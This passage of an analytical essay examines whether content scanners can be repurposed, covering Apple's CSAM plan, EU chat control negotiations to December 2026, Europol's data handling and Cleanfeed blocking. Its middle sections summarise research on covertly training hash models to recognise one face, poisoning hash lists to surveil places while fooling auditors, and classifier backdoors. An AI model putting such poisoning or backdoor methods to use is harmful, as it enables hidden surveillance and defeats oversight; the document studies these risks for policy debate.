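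Wise was unhappy with the result, and described the victims as "collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape", a phrase quoted by the law professor Goldman in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*. She wrote that the law neither forbids nor requires companies to scan for CSAM. She told lawmakers that they would have to impose a duty if they wanted one, and acknowledged that this would reduce the privacy of millions of people. Goldman thought she passed over that loss too quickly, as the opinion mentions encryption only twice. In his view, forced scanning of private files would create a dangerous opening for criminals and for governments that want to control their citizens. He would put the prosecution of offenders first.

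Goldman also observed that Apple had invited the pressure by voluntarily showing that it was willing to scan. That pressure may be the plan's clearest effect. Although the scanner never ran, campaigners and plaintiffs have used its announcement as a standard to hold Apple to, demanding that the company be compelled to do what it had proposed. West Virginia's attorney general joined them in February 2026 with a suit accusing Apple of letting people use iCloud to store and spread CSAM, which was still pending in July. These demands are evidence of pressure to make voluntary scanning compulsory, but none would extend it beyond CSAM, the original target.

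Apple has expanded the child-safety feature it did release, the warnings in Messages. As Apple described them in 2021, the warnings covered only still images, and parents had to switch them on. By August 2023 Apple had turned them on by default for all child accounts, extended them to video and to other parts of the system, including FaceTime messages and AirDrop, and let other companies' apps use the same technology. Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit* reports a further update that makes the feature respond to violent or graphic content as well as nudity.

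This expands the targets and the people covered, on the same devices and by the same company. It is a weak example of function creep in Koops's sense, because Apple announced the changes openly and the feature is still meant to protect children from disturbing pictures. Apple also says it gets no access to the content. The British government has announced plans to require companies such as Apple and Google to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets.

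## Whether a scanning system can be given a second target

In 2021, Apple and its critics argued, mostly from design documents, about whether anyone could make a CSAM scanner look for something else. Researchers have since built scanners of the same general type and tried to redirect them. Their results test the first premise of the function creep argument, that people can point a system at new targets.

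### What the software compares

A hash-matching scanner turns a picture into a string of bits and reports a match if that string is within a set distance of any string on its list. NeuralHash produces 96 bits, and PDQ, a perceptual hash published by Facebook, produces 256. Apple's design counted only identical strings as a match, while PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that companies run on their servers, also accepts close ones. The calculation contains nothing specific to children or abuse, so, like Apple's cryptography, it works the same way with any list.

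The list is kept secret so that offenders cannot read it, as in Apple's plan, but this also prevents users from checking it for entries that should not be there. Publishing only the hashes would not help, because users could not tell what a 96-bit hash stands for, and it could hurt victims. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researcher Neal Krawetz decoded PhotoDNA hashes into grey 26-by-26-pixel thumbnails, some clear enough to identify a person.

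### The case in "Bugs in our Pockets"

Abelson and thirteen co-authors, including the public-key cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argue that no technical feature limits a client-side scanner to abuse images. Only a policy keeps other pictures off the list of images it searches for, and a software update could let it read text, audio or video. Officials with legal powers can order the company, or the body that compiles the list, to add material, and others can bribe or coerce an employee or hack the computers involved. Because the list is secret, it is unclear how outsiders would find out.

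"Bugs in Our Pockets" contrasts phone scanning with systems whose construction limits what they do. Some speed cameras record only cars that break the limit at one spot, and photocopier software blocks the copying of banknotes. Telephone companies' wiretapping interfaces support a limited number of taps, which should each have a court order and which auditors can review. A scanner on every phone has no comparable limit on what it looks for or how many people it searches. The journal version (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) adds that the expense of surveillance protects people from their governments. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so investigators have to choose whom to tap, whereas a general scanner makes everyone's files cheap to search. This is an example of Volokh's cost-lowering slope. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a wiretap captures whole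 conversations and a scanner returns only matches.

Abelson and colleagues say that a government looking for dissidents might only need to add pictures of protest figures to the list. With hash matching, this would catch people who share copies of those pictures, which is what a censor wants, but miss new photographs of the same figures. In the journal version, they nevertheless expect pressure to add face recognition, since NCMEC also looks for missing children. Two experiments have tested whether a hash matcher can find new photographs of a chosen person or place.

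### A hash function that recognises one face

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, considered an attacker who supplies the hash function itself, such as an agency whose tool messaging companies must install by law. Many modern hash functions, including NeuralHash, are neural networks trained to give edited copies of a picture nearly the same fingerprint. The researchers also trained theirs to give different photographs of one chosen person nearly the same fingerprint, while keeping everyone else's photographs apart.

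They made ten of these dual-purpose models, each for a different person from a public collection of face photographs, and compared them with ten ordinary models. All the figures are medians, and the results varied considerably between targets:

| Measure | Ordinary model | Dual-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the target that it flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs of other people wrongly flagged as the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
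| Edited copies of listed pictures that it caught | 49.5% | 49.3% |

The dual-purpose models performed their official task as well as the ordinary ones, and they did not recognise people they had not been trained on. A single model trained on all ten people still flagged 51% of new photographs of them.

The recognition works only if the list contains a fingerprint close to those of the target's photographs, and one such entry was enough. Jain and colleagues used photographs of dogs as stand-ins for illegal images, and altered one so slightly that it looked almost the same but had the fingerprint they needed. An auditor reviewing the list would see a picture that belonged there. An auditor who tested the system with photographs of the target would notice the hidden function, but would first have to know whom to look for.

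The attack was easier to hide because the test system already made many mistakes. With a list of a million pictures, it wrongly flagged about 2,800 of every million harmless images, with or without the face function. Apple's own test of NeuralHash produced far fewer false matches. At a much stricter matching limit, the dual-purpose models still flagged 66% of the target's photographs, but they also flagged 66 of every million photographs of other people, about two thousand times Apple's rate. In a system with as few false matches as Apple's, somebody might ask why reviewers kept seeing ordinary faces.

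Apple's requirement of 30 matches would also have limited the attack. At a detection rate of 67%, a phone needs about 45 photographs of the target to produce 30 matches. The target's own phone would easily hold that many, but the phone of a stranger who had caught the target in the background once would not. This estimate assumes that the 67% rate, which Jain and colleagues measured with near matches allowed, would hold under Apple's exact matching.

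### A list that watches a place

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) changes only the list of fingerprints, not the hash function. People constantly photograph certain places, so an attacker who can get those photographs flagged and can see them has something close to a camera there. Each fingerprint matches little more than one view, so the attacker needs a set of entries that covers the many ways people might photograph the place.

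The researchers filled a list with 100,000 animal photographs in place of abuse images and added 5,000 altered ones, which they describe as poisoning 5% of the database. They tested this on four tourist sites, using photographs from Instagram, and on two rooms they filmed themselves. They report that the scanner flagged more than 40% of the photographs taken at the target location, against about 1% of unrelated pictures. The average share of target photographs flagged across the six places was 45% for NeuralHash and 36% for PDQ. The NeuralHash results ranged from 23% at the pyramids of Giza to 85% in one of the rooms, where the attacker could film every angle in advance.

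Ordinary changes to a scene weakened the attack. Its success rate fell from 57% to 36% in unfamiliar lighting and to 32% when someone had moved the furniture. It fell from 65% to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the frame, and to zero when they filled more than about a third. The attack therefore missed close portraits, which is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to know who was there.

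The 5% figure makes the attack sound harder than it is in one respect. A picture matches if it is close to any single entry, so the attack depends on the number of poisoned entries, not their share of the list. Jain and colleagues mention reports that NCMEC's database has more than five million hashes, and 5,000 entries would be at most 0.1% of that. But the attack is also harder than it sounds, because each poisoned entry needs its own illegal image, and the curators have to accept thousands of them without becoming suspicious.

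Hooda and colleagues also found that the settings which make a scanner good at its job make it easier to abuse. Their main NeuralHash tests let two fingerprints differ in about a tenth of their bits. To suppress the surveillance, they had to cut this to about a fiftieth, and the scanner then missed most edited copies of the stand-in illegal images:

| Share of edited copies caught | Looser matching | Matching tight enough to suppress surveillance |
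|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, light editing | 90% | 10% |
| NeuralHash, moderate editing | 40% | 2% |
| PDQ, light editing | 80% | 35% |
| PDQ, moderate editing | 30% | 15% |

Apple's design required identical fingerprints, which is stricter still, so the 40% surveillance rate does not apply to the system Apple announced. But by the same test, Apple's scanner would have missed nearly all moderately edited copies. To catch more of them, a company would have to loosen the matching, which would also make surveillance easier.

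### Two researchers who built one and advised against it

Before Apple's announcement, two Princeton researchers had designed a comparable system. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) describes protocols that check pictures in encrypted messages against a hash list and are practical on mobile devices. The protocols can optionally protect the list and keep users from learning about matches. The paper addresses harmful media in general, giving extremist content as an example alongside CSAM.

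When Apple announced its plan, Kulshrestha and Mayer wrote in The Washington Post that they had concluded such technology was dangerous. Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's* quotes their reason: "Our system could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship." Princeton CITP, their university's technology policy centre, called Apple's system "nearly identical" to theirs. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, a set of slides presented to the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes at least one difference. In the Princeton design the server learns whether each picture matches, whereas Apple's server could open nothing until an account passed a threshold. Apple's version therefore revealed less about each user, but neither design restricted what could go on the list.

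The inventors' warning is an expert judgement, not evidence from a scanner that was actually redirected. It carries some weight because inventors usually have reason to recommend their own inventions. Two years later, Apple's privacy director gave a similar warning about Apple's plan.

### The reply from two British officials

The most detailed defence of client-side scanning is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), by Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They wrote that they were not stating government policy. They concede that a scanner's operator cannot prove which images the scanner looks for, and that "mission creep" could follow. They think technology companies are unlikely to corrupt the list of target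 images. They worry more that a regulator responsible for more than child safety might legally but covertly add other material, such as terrorist images.

Levy and Robinson believe this is relatively simple to fix, with safeguards much like Apple's. Once lawmakers had removed the legal barriers, the child-protection charities would agree on a single list, publish a fingerprint of it and let outside auditors inspect the pictures. Cryptography would make any search fail if the list on a device differed from the published version. The company's moderators, NCMEC and the national police would each check a match in turn. Levy and Robinson add that scanning on servers carries many of the same risks, which people have tolerated for years. They think one can judge the risk only for a complete service, including its moderators and reporting rules.

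This defence works well against a crude attempt, such as adding a protest photograph, as Apple's human review would have. It does much less against the altered entries in the two experiments, because the auditor would see what looked like a genuine abuse image. The published fingerprint would confirm only that every user had the same doctored list. To catch Jain and colleagues' attack, an audit would also have to cover the hash function, including who trained it and on what data. Levy and Robinson expect each service to write its own software, and say that no competent government would want its own code inside commercial products. If they are right, the attacker Jain and colleagues describe has no opportunity, but a law requiring companies to install an official detection tool would provide one.

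Human moderation is the better safeguard, because both experiments assume that the attacker can see the flagged photographs. If the company's staff see them first, they find holiday pictures of Pisa or photographs of a stranger, and report nobody. The attack succeeds if the law requires matches to go straight to a public authority, which Jain and colleagues think realistic, or if the attacker works at the company, which Hooda and colleagues allow for. Levy and Robinson note with surprise that a few companies already skip the review. They are therefore right to insist on judging the whole service, but the protection they defend depends on institutions. Abelson and colleagues expect a government to change those institutions after the next terrorist scare, when "a little push" will be enough.

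The experiments show that it is technically possible to give a hash-matching system a second target, even one that a list of known pictures seems unable to express. They do not settle whether an attacker could get past curators and moderators who were doing their jobs. That depends on who supplies the hash function and who sees the matches first, which can differ between countries even when the software is the same.

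### What a new target costs

The effort of adding a target also depends on the type of detector. Volokh's argument turns on the cost of adding one more use to an existing system, and three common designs differ greatly in this respect:

| Detector | What someone has to change | What the new target covers | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash list | Add one entry | Copies of one picture | Whether everyone has the same list, but rarely what is on it |
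| Hash list, to find new photographs | Add thousands of entries, or retrain the hash function and add one | One place or one person | Very little, if the added images look illegal |
| Trained classifier | Collect labelled examples and retrain | A whole category, including pictures nobody has catalogued | How it behaves on test cases |
| Model that follows a written policy | Rewrite a sentence | Anything the sentence describes | The policy, if the operator publishes the one it uses |

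Levy and Robinson describe how Facebook finds abusive accounts with a neural network that condenses tens of thousands of facts about each account into a short summary. For each type of abuse, such as spam or scams, Facebook then trains a separate small classifier on examples that people have labelled. Once the network exists, much of the work of adding a new type is labelling examples, though the network may need retraining if the new type is very different. Levy and Robinson doubt that this method could find child abusers from account data alone, because trustworthy examples are scarce and offenders change their behaviour. The same reasoning suggests that it would be easy to add a target with plentiful examples, such as posts containing a party's slogan, which anyone could collect by the thousand in an afternoon.

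Classifiers can also contain hidden targets. Abelson and colleagues cite research on backdoors, in which someone who can influence the training examples makes a model respond to material outside its stated category. As with the doctored hash function, tests on ordinary cases would probably miss such a backdoor.

A language model that judges content against a written policy can be given a new target without a picture or labelled examples. To make it look for plans for a labour strike as well as plans for violence, an operator adds a few words to the policy. The model may be inaccurate, to a degree unknown until someone tests it, but that does not help the users it wrongly flags. Running such a model over every message also takes far more computing power than comparing short strings of bits, which discourages its use on phones more than in data centres. Laws against possessing illegal images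 do not prevent an operator from publishing a written policy, so outsiders could see when the target changed. They would still need a way to confirm that the model was applying the published version.

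## The European Union's chat control proposals, 2020 to 2026

"Chat control" is the critics' name for two European Union measures against child sexual abuse online. One is a temporary rule, first adopted in 2021, that allows messaging companies to scan private messages for abuse if they choose to. The other is a permanent regulation, proposed by the European Commission in May 2022 and still under negotiation at the start of December 2026. The original version would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, even end-to-end encrypted ones.

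The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have to agree on a text, usually in talks with the Commission called trilogues. A different government holds the Council's Presidency every six months and drafts the Council's compromise texts.

The compulsory scanning that the Commission proposed in 2022 never began, so the proposal is evidence only of what officials asked for. Voluntary scanning did take place, under a law with a stated purpose and an expiry date, so its history is also some evidence of how well such limits hold.

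### The temporary rule of 2021

Until December 2020, companies that scanned messages had to comply with the EU's general data protection law but not with the stricter ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. On 21 December 2020, a reform of telecommunications law widened the definition of a communications service to include webmail, messaging apps and internet calls. Scanning private messages then conflicted with the directive, which has no exception for detecting CSAM. Lawmakers responded with Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, which applied from 3 August 2021 and suspended two articles of the directive for companies that met certain conditions.

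EU law gave companies broad permission to scan from the beginning. Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026), a Norwegian page that reprints lawmakers' reasons for the current version of the rule, describes companies matching pictures against hash lists and running classifiers on text and traffic data. The rule covers known images, new images and grooming, which means approaching a child for sexual purposes. Lawmakers wrote it around what some companies were already doing, so scanning under EU law did not creep from pictures to conversations.

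A company may use the permission only to find, report and remove online child sexual abuse. Software that scans text should look only for patterns that point to abuse and should not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation, although it is hard to see how a program could recognise grooming without deducing some of it. The company must delete data immediately if it finds nothing, and no later than 12 months after detecting suspected abuse. It must also publish yearly figures, including its false alarm rate. No comparable law backed the promises Apple made in 2021.

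*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that scan on this basis.

### Detection orders in the 2022 proposal

The Commission's proposal of 11 May 2022 kept the same targets but removed companies' choice over whether to scan. An authority could have issued a detection order requiring a hosting or messaging service to search for known images, new images and grooming. The proposal made no exception for end-to-end encryption, so providers of encrypted messaging would in practice have had to install client-side scanning. Jain, Hooda and their colleagues showed that an attacker can secretly make such scanning target a person or a place.

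A new agency, the EU Centre, would keep the database of hashes and other indicators, vet scanning technologies, and filter companies' reports before passing them to the police. According to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), the Commission justified these measures by citing the rapid growth of abuse material online and the inadequacy of relying on companies to act voluntarily.

The proposal would have widened scanning beyond the temporary rule in three ways. Any service that received an order would have had to scan, scanning would have covered people who used encrypted services, and a new agency and Europol, the EU's police agency, would have received the results.

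### How lawmakers cut the proposal back

Opposition came early from inside the institutions. The Council's lawyers delivered a written opinion in April 2023. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), they consider it unlawful to scan people's communications without suspicion.

Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It accepted detection orders only against suspects, for a limited time and as a last resort, and required a judicial authority to approve each one. It excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the orders.

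The governments took two years longer to agree on a position. In January 2025 the Presidency circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), that removed detection orders and made the permission for voluntary scanning permanent. Under the draft, the regulation would not oblige companies to decrypt data or to scan in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner". Denmark, which held the Presidency later that year, tried to bring the orders back, even for encrypted services. Pingen reports that several governments objected, including Germany's, and that Denmark gave up in the autumn. On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted a position without detection orders.

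Some pressure to scan remained. The January draft had a review clause, which invited the Commission to assess within three years whether mandatory detection had become legally and technically possible. Negotiators were still discussing a review clause in June 2026. A company that found its service at risk of misuse would also have to take measures against that risk. No authority could order general scanning, but the January draft listed using the permission to scan among the measures a company could take to satisfy its regulator. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party who campaigns against both measures, called the November text a "Trojan Horse". His complaint is weaker now, because negotiators provisionally agreed in 2026 to leave the choice of measures, in principle, to the companies.

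Parliament wants authorities to be able to compel scanning, but only of particular users. The Council, which represents the governments, wants scanning to stay voluntary but would allow a company to scan everybody. Although it is compulsory, Parliament's version is narrower, because an order against a few suspects affects far fewer people than a voluntary search of all the unencrypted messages on a large service.

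Meister reports that the governments doubt the targeted orders in Parliament's version would be useful, because police can already request a suspect's data from a company and analyse it themselves. The governments also want scanning to keep finding as much abuse material as it does now. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) describes their worry that it would find less if companies could scan only individual users.

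### An expiry date that moved

The temporary rule had a sunset clause, under which it would originally lapse in August 2024 unless lawmakers renewed it. As that date approached, Parliament's civil liberties committee backed an extension until May 2025, described as a one-off in the headline of European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online: MEPs endorse one-off extension of current rules*. The final agreement extended the rule to 3 April 2026. According to European Parliament's *How the EU is fighting child sexual abuse online*, lawmakers said they wanted to finish the permanent regulation and avoid further extensions.

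In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the rule by two years. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for a narrower extension, until August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online: support for extending voluntary rules until August 2027*. Parliament's version would have let companies look for new images and grooming only after a user, a trusted organisation or an authority had made a concrete report. Two rounds of talks with the Council failed within a week. On 26 March Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, and the rule expired on 3 April.

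Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. The conservative EPP group later called the lapse an unprecedented blind spot, because the law now barred companies from flagging abuse material. But Meister reports that the big companies that had been scanning continued to do so, although it was now illegal. If so, the lapse shows very little about how many cases the police lose when scanning stops, but it does show that the expiry of a legal permission does not by itself end the practice it allowed.

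On 18 June Roberta Metsola, the president of the Parliament, told national leaders that it was time to seek a deal on the temporary rule at second reading, the next stage of the procedure. The rule had already expired and could not be extended, so the Council had to adopt the whole text again as a new regulation, which it did on 2 July. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a Presidency note from June, called this approach "without precedent".

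At first reading, a majority of the votes cast is enough to reject a proposal. At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless an absolute majority of all members, then 360, votes to reject or amend it. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that 314 members voted for rejection and 276 against on 9 July. The rule therefore passed, although 311 votes had been enough to stop it in March. Because rejection needed 360 votes, abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against rejection.

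An amendment to limit scanning to people whom judges had identified as suspects also received more votes for than against, 322 to 255, but missed the required threshold, according to Breyer's account in the blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). One important amendment, which excludes communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", did reach the threshold. The Council accepted it on 23 July, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 now applies until 3 April 2028.

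Lawmakers made the rule to last about three years, but it will have lasted more than six and a half, less a gap of under four months. The expiry date still mattered, because it forced votes that would not otherwise have taken place, and the renewed rule is narrower than the old one. Breyer dismisses the encryption exclusion as symbolic, since companies do not scan encrypted messages anyway, but it means that a company that later wanted to put a scanner on its users' phones could not rely on this permission.

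### Renewal, widening and other crimes

Critics often describe all of this as one creeping process, but the two tracks have moved in different directions:

| Dimension | Temporary rule, as renewed in July 2026 | Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Permanent regulation, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Known images, new images, grooming | The same | Disputed: Parliament wants known images only |
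| People covered | All users of services that choose to scan, except in end-to-end encrypted messages | Users of any service under an order, encrypted or not | Disputed: everybody, or specific users |
| Recipients | Police and child-protection organisations | EU Centre, national police and Europol | EU Centre and police; Europol must justify each request for the Centre's personal data |
| Voluntary to compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory under an order | Voluntary scanning, perhaps with targeted orders as well |

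Renewing the temporary rule prolonged an existing practice without giving it a new use. Compulsory scanning of encrypted messages would have been a large expansion, but its purpose would still have been to protect children. Function creep in the strict sense would require a new purpose, such as searching for evidence of drug dealing or terrorism.

Reading conversations for signs of grooming is arguably different in kind from matching catalogued pictures. But Koops's definition of function creep also requires that people have failed to acknowledge the change, and members of the European Parliament have debated this distinction in public and voted in March 2026 to restrict the use of scanning for grooming. No law or negotiating text has extended the scanning to other crimes, although Europol asked for this.

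### The meeting of July 2022

In July 2022, weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, met Monique Pariat, the head of the Commission department responsible for home affairs. Journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network obtained the minutes through a freedom-of-information request. According to Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023), in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*, Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce. It also wanted the detection technology applied to other crimes, which it suggested writing into the regulation, and no limits on how it could use the data.

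In the minutes, one speaker argues that the EU Centre should do no filtering because "even an innocent image might contain information" that could later be useful to the police. The speaker's name is blacked out, but the journalists conclude from the exchange that it was a Europol official. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* also quotes a remark from the minutes that "Quality data was needed to train algorithms." Europol declined to comment on internal meetings, but said that it must receive relevant information to protect EU citizens from serious and organised crime, including child sexual abuse.

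The minutes are the best evidence in the European debate that someone with power would want to redirect a scanner built for child protection. They are an official record from the time, Europol made the request and would have received the data, and the officials who heard the request were responsible for the proposal. Apple's critics in 2021 could only predict such a request. However, the minutes summarize only one meeting, and the journalists' account does not name the other crimes Europol had in mind.

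The request also came when expansion would have been easiest, because nobody had built the system or passed the law and adding a crime would have meant adding a few words to a draft. Lawmakers have not done so in more than four years of negotiation. They have also moved away from the access to data that Europol wanted. Under the Commission's text, Europol would have received every report that was not "manifestly unfounded" and had access to the Centre's databases. Under the provisional agreement that the Presidency described in June 2026, Europol would have to justify each request for personal data held by the Centre, and the Centre could not keep or forward manifestly unfounded reports.

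Fotiadis and colleagues see Europol's influence in the Commission's original text. The July meeting cannot have shaped that text, because the Commission had published it in May. But Europol may have influenced it earlier, since the agency says the Commission rightly consulted it about the Centre.

### Europol's record with data

A request from Europol matters more if the agency has already stretched its limits. On 30 April 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the large datasets that Europol was collecting for analysis. On 3 January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data the agency had held for more than six months, according to the German Bundestag paper *Mögliche illegale Datensammlung bei Europol*.

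A separate dispute concerned encrypted phone services that criminal networks used. In 2020 and 2021 police forces hacked or infiltrated three of them, EncroChat, Sky ECC and Anom, and Europol's job was mainly to pass the messages between national forces. Computer Weekly reports that Europol quietly kept copies, including more than 60 million exchanges from EncroChat, and had its own analysts work on them. There were far too many messages for people to read, so Europol began to develop seven machine-learning models to run on the whole EncroChat dataset.

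When the EDPS started a formal review, Europol argued that machine learning posed no new kind of risk to people's rights. Inspectors who visited in September 2021 found that staff had written almost no documentation while developing the models. Europol never used those models in its operations, because the law gave it no mandate to develop AI for criminal investigations.

The law changed in June 2022, about five months after the deletion order, when Regulation (EU) 2022/991 came into force. One of its stated aims was to let police analyse large and complex datasets, and Computer Weekly reports that the regulation gave Europol a mandate for AI, which it had lacked. According to Statewatch's *Empowering the police, removing protections*, Europol may now also receive personal data directly from private companies in cases involving the online spread of CSAM.

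The EncroChat episode is closer to function creep than anything in the two scanning laws, because Europol was supposed to relay the data but put it to new uses before anyone outside the agency had discussed them. An important difference from scanning is that the police had collected the messages from networks they already suspected. Regulatory restraint worked at first, but a regulator can only enforce existing law, and lawmakers rewrote that law within months. Something similar happened in Sweden, where preventive tapping was at first limited to a few foreigners.

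Europol already receives reports from voluntary scanning by another route. American companies send suspected CSAM to NCMEC, and since October 2023 a Europol system called EU Cares has automatically downloaded those reports, compared them with Europol's databases and sent the results to national police. By January 2025 it had made 780,000 referrals. The EDPS found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating this work, and warned of "severe consequences" if the data were wrong. Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as unconfirmed and add alerts for anomalies.

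Correctiv's 2026 investigation *They protect the law while breaking it* draws on internal documents and accounts by former officials to describe a parallel computer system at Europol that lacked basic legal safeguards. Staff could use it to search phone records, identity documents and location data, including data about people not suspected of a crime.

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol regulation to replace the existing one. It would make the agency a "global information hub" at an extra cost of €1 billion between 2028 and 2034, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol*. The campaign group EDRi counts it as the third reform in six years in *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026). The legal scholar Bellaert argues in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*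 that the proposal extends Europol's powers without fixing known weaknesses in its accountability.

Some of this is mission creep, and the Commission has proposed it openly. It is relevant to scanning because the Europol regulation governs what the agency may do with the data it receives under the scanning regulation. A strict purpose limit in the scanning regulation would protect people less if the Europol regulation let the agency combine and reuse whatever it received.

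### The arguments over voluntary scanning

In November 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection organisation, argued that services already match pictures against lists of known images, and that this works well without sacrificing privacy. The following month Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, quoted a statement in which a coalition of child-rights advocates asked for a permanent law that would let companies choose to look for all kinds of child sexual abuse, including grooming. The anoni.net community's *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026) reports both statements.

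The coalition demands more than the IWF's evidence supports. Matching against a list of confirmed abuse images leaves little to interpretation, but a classifier will sometimes wrongly flag family photographs or teenagers' jokes.

The coalition also has a strong reason for going further, because a child being abused now does not yet appear on any list. Hash matching would miss newly generated images too. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022), on a page it has since updated.

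In November 2026, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

Almost 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter asking the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026) published the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* on the eve of a vote by the governments' ambassadors. The number of signatures shows how widely specialists share the concern, but it is not a new test of any scanner.

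Meister reports that the Council's lawyers also rejected the 2026 compromise because it would still involve a general search of private communications, though they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, says that mass surveillance without suspicion is still unlawful when companies carry it out voluntarily.

The reasons lawmakers gave for the temporary rule lend this some support. Lawmakers called it a "temporary and strictly limited" exception and acknowledged that permanent, general monitoring of everyone's communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Making the rule permanent would remove one of the features they used to defend it.

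Figures on accuracy are scarce. Germany's federal police told Computer Weekly that 99,375 of the 205,728 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024, or 48.3%, were not relevant under criminal law. This percentage is not the error rate of any one scanner, because the reports come from many companies using different methods, and a report can be irrelevant to German prosecutors without being a software mistake.

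A representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning does not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate. This is an opponent's reading, but it concerns the central legal question, and the Commission was asking for an extension. The renewed rule requires companies to supply better figures, including the amount of data they process, the cases they find, their false alarms and the complaints they receive. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the rule took effect, and the negotiators hoped to settle the permanent version before then.

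### Where the negotiations stood in December 2026

Negotiators at the sixth trilogue, at the end of September, agreed on the EU Centre's tasks but not on private messages. On 18 November Germany's mission to the EU sent Berlin a confidential cable, which the French outlet Contexte obtained and the German site netzpolitik.org published. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would have allowed searches only for images, and some only for known images. France and Hungary called the detection of grooming a red line. Parliament's negotiators held out for searches of specific users, limited to known material and approved in advance.

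According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Ireland, which held the Presidency, considered bypassing the negotiators and taking the talks to the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, defended Parliament's refusal to compromise by saying that the courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

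The institutions seemed to have settled the question of encryption in June, but accounts of their agreement differ. Meister reported that they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. According to the Presidency's note from the same month, the regulation would apply to encrypted services, but nobody could oblige them to decrypt messages or create access to them. The difference matters for client-side scanning. If the law excludes encrypted messages, a company has no permission to scan them on the phone, but if it merely imposes no duty, a company might scan them voluntarily.

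In late November the Irish Presidency proposed a text that reportedly removes the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter, whose outlet published the leaked document, cites the German Bar Association's warning that the change could open the way to client-side scanning. No company would have to install it, but without that protection, campaigners could press encrypted services to scan, as they have pressed Apple since it withdrew its own plan.

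The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a negotiating mandate, and the Presidency hoped to conclude the talks at the next trilogue, set for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rule will continue to apply until 3 April 2028.

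## Deployed systems that were, and were not, put to other uses

British internet providers began blocking pages of child abuse images in the mid-2000s, and in 2011 a court ordered the largest of them to use the same equipment to block a site for pirated films. This case shows what can happen to a system's limits once it is in use. Apple's plan and the EU's proposal for compulsory scanning cannot show this because neither has been put into operation.

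### Cleanfeed and the film studios

BT launched its blocking system, Cleanfeed, in 2004 to enforce a list of web addresses that the IWF compiles and updates twice a day. Arnold (2014) describes the system in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, a High Court judgment on later blocking orders. Cleanfeed first checks whether a customer's request is going to a server that hosts anything on the list. If it is, a second stage compares the full web address with the list and blocks any match. BT can therefore block one page without blocking others on the same server. Like a hash matcher, the equipment works the same way with any list.

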